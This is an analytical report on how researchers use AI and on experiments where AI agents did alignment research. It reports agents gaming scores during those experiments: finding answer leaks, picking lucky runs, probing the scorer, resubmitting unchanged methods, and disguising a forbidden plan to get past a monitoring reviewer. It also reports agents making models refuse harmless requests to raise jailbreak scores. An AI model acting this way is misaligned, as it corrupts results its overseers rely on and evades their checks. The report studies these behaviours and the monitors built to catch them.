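University researchers use AI for more than writing code. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Automated tools classified the messages so that nobody at the company had to read them. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading or writing. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), gives the shares as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication.

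Message counts probably overstate how much the scientists use AI for reading. Someone working through an unfamiliar paper may send a dozen short questions, while one message to a coding agent can start hours of analysis. The study also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who reported the largest efficiency gains in coding. Even so, the scientists do use AI to read papers, so it can replace practice in reading as well as in programming. A researcher who asks for a summary may never see the methods section, where a missing control would often be visible.

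The scientists also used ChatGPT to develop ideas, and about 68% sent at least three messages for this purpose during the study. They supplied a specific question and asked for help with it in roughly 35% of these messages, asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in 36%, and asked it to propose research questions in only 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often let AI suggest topics while they are still exploring but usually bring their own question once they are developing a particular study. So most of them still chose their own questions, although ChatGPT may have influenced which questions they thought of.

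On average, scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. That could mean that they were more careful with these requests, or that ChatGPT's first answers to them were worse. Scientists may also have checked answers outside the chat, where the records wouldn't show it. Opening the cited paper or rerunning a calculation is a better check than asking the same model to look again. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they had trouble with checking.

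Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions from personal plans in August and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that writing made up 32% of Claude sessions. Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who considered generating ideas and gathering data the most important activities for their results, but researchers used Claude little for either.

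This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that most scientists used AI for ideas, because a scientist who sends three messages about ideas and three hundred about other things still counts towards the 68%. The companies also studied different people using different products, and one counted messages while the other counted sessions. The share of work matters more for the value of research judgment than the number of people who have tried using AI for ideas, and by that measure Anthropic found little delegation of ideas.

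Anthropic had an AI model rate how capable AI could be at each research task, then compared the ratings with actual use. AI use on the top-rated fifth of tasks was two to four times what the time researchers spend on them would predict. The bottom fifth, which included most physical tasks, got almost no use. Alignment research involves hardly any physical work, so it is less protected from automation than most sciences. In an economic model in the same study, current AI capabilities roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step raises it by up to 15 or 16 times. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that follow from the study's assumptions, not as forecasts.

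The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which agents updated old scientific programs. The agents made the programs faster and easier to maintain, but much of the human work shifted from writing code to verifying results. These researchers could compare a new program's output with the old one's, a check that alignment researchers often lack.

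Neither study of scientists identifies alignment researchers. Liao and colleagues divide their sample into seven fields, including computer science. Many alignment researchers work at companies or non-profits and wouldn't qualify for an academic plan. Alignment researchers' coding habits are probably closer to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff, and their reading and writing habits closer to those of academics.

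### From activity to research results

Researchers' use of AI is much easier to count than their discoveries. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. Agents may have caused some of this increase, but the company's computing power also grew substantially over the period, which would have led researchers to run more experiments anyway. Even if agents caused the whole increase, researchers may not have learned more, because ten poorly chosen experiments can teach less than one good one.

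Spending data have the same weakness. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes notes that the increase can reflect more expensive models and changes in how the agents work, as well as more activity. OpenAI researchers also don't pay these prices out of a grant. A small alignment group spending at the October rate would need more than half a million dollars a year for each researcher, so OpenAI's usage is weak evidence of what such a group would choose to delegate.

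According to The Rundown AI, METR found in an assessment published in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This is better evidence of useful work than tokens or running time, but METR couldn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress on well-defined benchmarks also may not carry over to alignment research, where defining the problem well is often the hard part.

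Counts of finished work can also mislead. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such an error by following the proof. An alignment experiment with a faulty control may look just as finished but take much longer to correct, and until then a tally of experiments or papers would include it as progress.

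Outsiders can do little to check most of these records. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold most data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer their own questions. It let three outside groups design studies of Claude's use but still collected the data for them. Studying whether junior alignment researchers check agents' work less than senior ones do, for example, would require that kind of access and some information about who the users are.

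*How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, describes a public dataset of more than 250,000 queries to Ai2's own tools. The dataset includes the full text of the queries and records which sections people expanded, which citations they clicked and which reports they reopened days later. A click on a citation is at least a sign that someone went to look at the source, which chat messages alone can't show. Nobody has published comparable data on whether researchers read the code their agents write.

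## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs show which tasks researchers give to agents, but not how well agents do alignment research. Anthropic tested this in two experiments published in 2026. In each, agents devised, tried and revised their own methods for an alignment problem, and Anthropic compared their results with those of human researchers. The agents scored higher both times, but people had already defined the problems so that a score could measure success.

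### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first experiment concerned how to train an AI system that is more capable than its human supervisors, who can't always tell which of its answers are right. Researchers study this problem using weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model (the teacher) stands in for the human supervisor and a strong model (the student) stands in for the system. The student is trained on the teacher's judgments, and the aim is for it to outperform the teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they also examined whether students copy their teachers' mistakes.

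Measuring success takes three training runs, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out as follows:

1. Fine-tune the teacher on correct answers and test it. This gives the teacher's score.
2. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers and test it. This gives the student's score.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the student on correct answers and test it. This gives the student's ceiling.

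Burns and colleagues combined the three into a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's ceiling − teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student would get 80% right if it had learned from correct answers. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4% right.

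### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used a student about eight times the size of its teacher. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each agent had an isolated workspace and the authors' code for the earlier methods, and the agents shared a forum for findings and a place to exchange code. The authors kept the correct answers out of the workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained models, analysed the results and decided what to try next, without being told what steps to follow. After five days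 and 800 cumulative hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. It closely resembled a method the two authors had already tuned, which used only the teacher's confident answers. A more elaborate method estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example, corrected its answers to match, and scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues say they could still understand the agents' ideas, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

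### What people did in the April experiment

The authors chose the problem partly because it has a single, objective measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls it unusually well suited to automation and warns that most alignment problems are much messier. The authors picked the two models so that there was a wide gap to close, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took under two hours. They built datasets for chat, maths and code, and tried to remove patterns that would give answers away. In the code data, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so a student couldn't score well by guessing that solutions to hard problems are wrong.

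The researchers also suggested different starting directions to the agents, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached a bit under three times the human score, compared with more than four times with the hints. Agents did worse when given more detailed instructions, whether a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas written in advance by Claude. The fixed workflow led them to start full training runs before they had run small tests of whether an idea made sense.

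Finally, people had to deal with reward hacking. Some agents found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, so they could ignore the teacher. Others selected lucky training runs, or used the scoring system to learn some of the hidden answers. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

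Anthropic found and disqualified the gamed entries, which required understanding what the experiment was for. On the maths and code datasets, some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so an ordinary generalisation test would not have caught them. They were useless only because they provided no evidence about learning from a weak teacher. Anthropic therefore let the agents compete only on the chat data and kept the maths and code data for testing the finished methods.

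### How far the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best methods from the chat data and applied them to the other datasets, adjusting settings but not the methods. The better method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human-tuned score. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. This method relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

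The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, using the method that had scored 0.78. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the model's own preferences was too crude, and they tested only this one method. But they also think that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. A small alignment team that adopts an agent's method would therefore have to check it on its own models, even if the original score was high.

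The comparison with the two authors is reasonable in some ways, because they worked on the same problem with the same measure and could revise their work as they went. But they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, so 0.23 reflects how good the earlier methods were and is weak evidence of what two researchers could have invented in a week. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs are closer, since those 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment.

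Unlimited submissions also inflated the agents' score by letting them keep adjusting their methods to the test set. But this can't easily explain the 0.94 on maths, where most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2. So the agents very likely found better methods than the ones they started with, although the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 overstates their advantage over people.

### Ten alignment failures in August 2026

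Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce each of ten known faults in a small language model. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, got its code approved by a monitoring model, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

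Methods were scored on how much of the safety gap they closed, which is the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

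| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Size of larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Contradicts its own stated belief under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
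| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
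| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% | 2× |

For every fault, the top-scoring method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on the larger models in the table, though these were still small, at up to 14 billion parameters. The methods also did better than no training in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one model generates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour in another. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten faults together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

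The check on general abilities could miss sizable drops. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the methods as preserving capability, while the revised version calls them "largely preserving". The revised wording is more accurate, since an appendix shows that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. The methods still passed because the check used so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

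The choice of benchmarks mattered even more. Chen and colleagues ran three teams of agents on jailbreaks and scored each team on only one benchmark. Every team raised its score, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. Some agents also raised their scores by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so a separate check had to reject those methods. Whether agents produce a useful fix can therefore depend on which tests people choose.

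Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, had about 60 hours to create training data for it. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising for the same Petri audit used in this comparison, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many others, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace it.

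### The comparison with 28 safety researchers

Anthropic recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. For each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

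This comparison is much less fair than the one in April, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The best human proposal for deception was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, and the agents' winning method used the same core idea. The researcher described the proposal's settings as starting values to tune but never got to tune them, while the agents made more than 150 attempts at this fault. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen one failed run might have fixed the problem with a small change.

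The presentation of the results also makes the gap look larger. On deception, Anthropic compares the average of the agents' best methods across several runs (85%) with the average of all six human ideas (20%). The agents' lead over the best human idea was 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' score. A lead on the benchmarks may not make a model safer, either. When Chen and colleagues audited four of the agents' deception methods with Petri, the top-ranked method did no better than one from the middle of the ranking.

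Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. The experiment does show that a cheap search can beat untested expert proposals. The 6.4 hours amount to 32 hours of agent time, which cost about $130 in model fees, excluding processors, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. A fairer test of skill would give researchers the same processors and the same chance to iterate, or compare their ideas with the agents' first proposals.

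The human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which agents chose their own direction. In another test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early work more varied, but this effect disappeared after about 20 methods. This seems to conflict with the April experiment, where varied starting directions helped a lot. The August agents were a newer model and had a literature survey, and either could explain the conflicting results.

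The survey also meant that the agents always had human ideas to work from. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. The experiment suggests that an extra idea from an experienced researcher adds little when the literature already contains good ones. It can't show how agents would do on a problem nobody has written about.

### Catching reward hacking by the agents

In August, Chen and colleagues built more safeguards into the experiment from the start. The agents couldn't read the test data, and each had to describe its method before seeing any results. One monitoring model checked whether the code used forbidden data, and another checked that the description matched the code. After each run, a third monitor read the full record of the agent's work, including its written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

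They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 records, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others had made training data that imitated a benchmark, or had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for its fault, and none became one of the paper's reported methods.

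The true rate could be higher, since 2.4% counts only what the monitors caught. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can find reward hacking in long records of agents' research. In a typical record, only one command out of 264 was part of the cheating. The best model scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. But these models had to identify the exact commands, which is harder than noticing that something in a record is wrong. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

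Reward hacking also appears to be more common when the task is less tightly defined. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) found it in 2.9% of attempts at narrow tasks and 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, across 17 models that were not told to cheat. A low rate in an experiment with fixed benchmarks is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in research where the agent also designs the test.

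### What the agents replaced

In both experiments, agents did almost all of the fast implementation that Perez valued most in 2024. They wrote the code, ran the experiments, tuned the methods and fixed what failed. They also read the literature, which many people consider part of a researcher's training. On problems with a reliable score and short training runs, a researcher whose main strength is quick implementation now adds little.

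Agents also took over some research judgment by deciding what to try next. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments can make up for weaker research taste, and the results support this for the problems it chose. But the method requires cheap trials, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. A search that tries 150 methods also doesn't show whether agents could have picked the best ones in advance.

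People still did most of the work that made the scores trustworthy. Before a benchmark was admitted to the August experiment, someone read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers to check that the answer key was right and that bad answers showed the fault being tested rather than a misunderstanding of the test. Other people decided how large a loss of ability to tolerate and which data to keep hidden. These jobs involve specification and verification, but they also require an understanding of code, because somebody who doesn't know how a scoring system works will struggle to see how an agent could exploit it.

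Agents may learn to build the measures too, but they weren't very good at it in October 2026. Li and colleagues asked an agent to create benchmarks that would be hard for other research agents. When it worked alone, its benchmark was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. On one topic, a one-sentence human instruction on what to test lowered the score to 83, and detailed instructions with selected source material lowered it to 66. On a second topic, detailed instructions lowered the score less, from 91 to 84. The agent ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, so a stronger model might need less help. The experiment covered only one kind of benchmark, and the version without human help was run only once.

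For much of alignment research, nobody knows how to write a good measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such work hard to supervise, because it has no clear test of success and people make systematic errors in judging it. Their main example is deciding whether a large and varied body of evidence shows that a new model is safe. They argue that training agents to satisfy human reviewers will leave mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss. They expect agents to eventually write their own measures, and a hidden flaw in one would then affect every result that other agents optimise against it. A flawed measure written by a person can do the same damage, so writing a good one becomes more valuable as more agents optimise against it.

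## Tests of research judgment in models and people

In both of Anthropic's experiments, people had chosen the problem before the agents started work. It is hard to test whether a model could make that choice well, because research proposals have no answer key. In 2025, *TastyBench* used citations as a substitute and had models predict which papers would collect them fastest. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a poor measure of quality. Newer tests rely on expert opinion, hindsight or the results of experiments, and they give very different impressions of how good models' judgment is.

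### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests never tried. The team added some of its own and ended up with 45 questions. Claude then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of mostly automated filters cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

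Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. A score of 1 meant typical output from a language model, 3 meant an idea that a research fellow might mention over lunch, and 5 meant something worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. The raters also recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements with one other rater and revised their scores. The four raters of each question formed two separate pairs, so each pair's scores provided an independent check on the other's. Raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal across both stages.

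For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Of the roughly 14,000 comparisons the ratings allow, 166 met this standard. Four proposals appeared in a large share of them, so the team limited every proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in the original discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert accuracy.

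Nineteen models released between October 2025 and July 2026 were tested. Claude Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest with 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only barely. Even if all nineteen models had guessed independently, there would be a more than one in three chance of at least one scoring that high. The test predates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose judgment other researchers have measured in different ways.

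### How often researchers agree with each other

The 77% applies only to unusually clear-cut pairs. When Baig and colleagues compared all the preferences that researchers had formed on their own, these matched the preferences of held-out colleagues just 53% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Agreement rose well above chance only when the researcher was strongly confident and had also discussed the proposals:

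| Preferences compared with held-out colleagues' | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart, same question | 46% | 83% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart, different questions | 59% | 79% |

Some of these figures rest on very few comparisons (the 83% on 18). Discussion improved agreement only where a researcher was strongly confident afterwards, and the first row shows no general improvement. Averaging two partners' original scores didn't help, so the conversations probably added something that the separate ratings lacked.

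Recordings of the conversations give some idea of why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More careful reading and a better knowledge of the literature could fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Two good researchers could keep disagreeing about those things at least until someone ran the project.

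The 53% agreement rate is probably lower than researchers would reach on proposals in general. One model wrote all 135 proposals and the same filters selected them, so many were similar in quality, and over 70% of the scores were a 2 or a 3. Researchers also spend longer than ten minutes when choosing a real project. But agreement was again around 50% when the team separately had researchers compare model-written proposals with reworded human ones. Neither group had a discussion stage.

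The 77% is also uncertain, ranging from 70% to 82% depending on which appearances of the four common proposals the team removes. About 40% of the answer key came from one researcher's preferences, so the test partly measures how well a model's choices match that person's taste.

The comparison between researchers and models also depends heavily on discussion. Before they talked, researchers who were strongly confident and saw a two-point difference agreed with colleagues on 59% of pairs from different questions, about the same as Fable 5's overall score. The two figures are not based on the same pairs, so they aren't directly comparable. But the human lead on TASTE is for researchers who have discussed a proposal with a colleague, and a researcher working alone might not have much of a lead.

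### Where models and researchers diverged

Many models were sensitive to the order in which they saw the two proposals. For some models, swapping the order changed the stated probability that one proposal was better by an average of up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to cancel the effect, but the models most affected by order still tended to score lower.

Models also gave too much weight to the question behind a proposal. Models and human raters both had instructions to judge the idea itself rather than how well it answered the question. But when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well they answered it. When Fable 5 saw the questions, it judged 69% of different-question pairs correctly but only 31% of same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five major models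 on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though with only 18 such pairs, this is about three more correct answers per model. A model trained to be a helpful assistant may favour the most direct answer to a request, even when a good mentor would prefer an idea that changes the question.

With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model gained from more reasoning in both formats.

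The models also seem to have given novelty less weight than the researchers did, even though they could often recognise the newer idea. When asked which of two proposals was more important, the models gave answers that closely matched their own overall preferences but only weakly predicted the researchers'. Their answers about which was more novel predicted the researchers' preferences much better, but had almost no connection with their own.

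The exact scores are not very reliable, because small changes to the set-up moved them a lot. In the main test, models predicted what a particular researcher would prefer. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. When the models were shown examples of past ratings along with the scoring guide, Kimi K3 reached 66% and Opus 5 fell to 41%. Models that saw examples often relied on crude rules, such as noting which techniques a given researcher tended to like.

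Baig and colleagues also tested model-written ideas more realistically by entering two in a real selection round for the fellowship in December 2025, without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team had picked these two by hand from forty, so even the middling result partly reflected human judgment.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

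In June 2026, Anthropic published a test that compared models' suggestions for next steps with what its researchers had actually done. It searched the researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March for open-ended investigations, such as working out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various models were shown the session up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, better 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, better 64% of the time.

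That doesn't mean Mythos Preview generally chooses better next steps than Anthropic's researchers, because every researcher in the sample had just made a poor choice and a model could often win by suggesting almost anything else. Anthropic acknowledges this. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

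But the second sample is biased in the opposite direction. A fair comparison would use moments picked without knowing how they turned out. As a rough guide, suppose every moment belongs to one of these two kinds and the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. The model's suggestions would then beat the researchers' overall only if the researchers took a wrong turn more than two thirds of the time.

As the judge, Claude may also have favored suggestions that resembled its own. It had the outcome of the researcher's step but had to predict the outcome of the model's. The 20% result shows that Claude didn't always favor the models, but a milder bias could still have raised all their scores.

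The improvement from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is better evidence than either figure alone because every model was compared with the same human choices. Part of the improvement could come from how Anthropic found the moments, since the researchers were working with Claude when they took the detours. If an older model had encouraged a detour, that model would probably suggest it again in the test and lose.

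### Choosing experiments on a set problem

Running the experiments that participants propose tests their research judgment without relying on expert opinion or a judge with hindsight. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems, including how to make a model resist adversarial prompts. Each participant described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent implemented them, so coding ability couldn't decide the outcome. Everyone had up to 40 hours on one processor per problem. At least two experts attempted each problem without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best of their attempts became the human standard.

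Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the expert's salary accounted for most of the difference. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

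These problems came with a quick and reliable score, which many alignment problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never worked without the score, so they might have slowed down too.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented method, meaning one with a major component that doesn't exist in the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this result alone doesn't show that models lack creativity. On these problems, the experts also did well by combining and adapting known techniques.

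*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left more of the choice to the models. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, every model proposed and ranked five small experiments working alone and another five working as a team of several copies. One run produced nothing because the model's provider refused the request, which left 415 experiments. Other agents then attempted all of them, regardless of rank. A panel of AI models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

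The models were worse at picking from their own lists. Their top choice matched the panel's favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke couldn't show that it was any better than the experiment the model had listed first. A researcher could therefore use a model to produce a list of options without trusting its ranking. However, the panel consisted entirely of AI models, including two of the six Kanke tested, so human experts might have chosen different favourites.

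### Why the tests give different answers

The tests cover different parts of research judgment and also disagree about who or what decides the right answer:

| Test | What the model chooses | What decides the right answer | Best or main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two project proposals | A confident researcher's preference | 60%, against 77% for other researchers |
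| Anthropic | A next step where a researcher went wrong | A Claude model with hindsight | Preferred to the researcher's step 64% of the time |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A series of experiments on a set problem | Scores on hidden test data | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Kanke | The best of its own five experiment ideas | A panel of AI models | Better than a random pick |

Fable 5's 60% on TASTE can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 64% on Anthropic's test, because TASTE measures agreement with researchers, while Anthropic's test measures how often the model won against researchers who had made a mistake. A model with better judgment than the ten raters would lose marks on TASTE whenever it was right and they were wrong.

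Five models took both tests, and the results for three of them help show how different the tests are. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 51%, 55% and 59% on Anthropic's test, but 54%, 45% and 49% on TASTE. All the TASTE scores are consistent with guessing. So each new model was better at continuing an investigation, but not noticeably better at predicting which proposals safety researchers would like.

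A plausible reason is that a researcher in the middle of an investigation has a clear goal, recent results and error messages to work from, and soon finds out whether a step helped. Someone choosing a safety project has to predict how a technique will generalise, how future AI systems will behave and whether the answer will matter. The human raters disagreed most often about these questions.

Models can be better at finding research directions than at working out the details. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 model-written proposals in four areas of AI research with what researchers there later published. The models mostly found the directions that researchers were pursuing, but were much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers then took. However, a direction's popularity is weak evidence that it is good, and a safety researcher may add most by working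 on something few others have noticed.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests choices at forks in long research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. That is nearly identical to the top score on TASTE but more impressive, because a model gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the options presented in both orders. Independent guessing would earn credit a quarter of the time.

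### Whether judgment will stay scarce

Under the bottleneck argument, human judgment becomes more valuable only as long as models can't match it. AI companies still leave the largest decisions to people. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and Kanke cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas. In September 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1 well below its own researchers and engineers in AI research and development. But companies may also keep people in charge because they want someone accountable, so this practice doesn't prove that people make better decisions.

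Anthropic's June article describes research taste as a human advantage "for now", but suggests that models may learn it after failing at it for a while, as they did with explaining jokes. It adds that AI advances mostly through small improvements, which need little inspiration. On that view, models could drive much of the progress without ever having great taste, though each person who sets a direction would then steer far more work.

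Models are already learning research judgment for problems with measurable results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes giving models records of past experiments and asking them to predict which new changes would work. In one case, records from three other projects reduced the loss from picking the wrong option by 78%. People build intuition from experience in a similar way, but a model can draw on thousands of experiments it never ran. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) proposes models used only to decide which of an agent's ideas deserve computing time.

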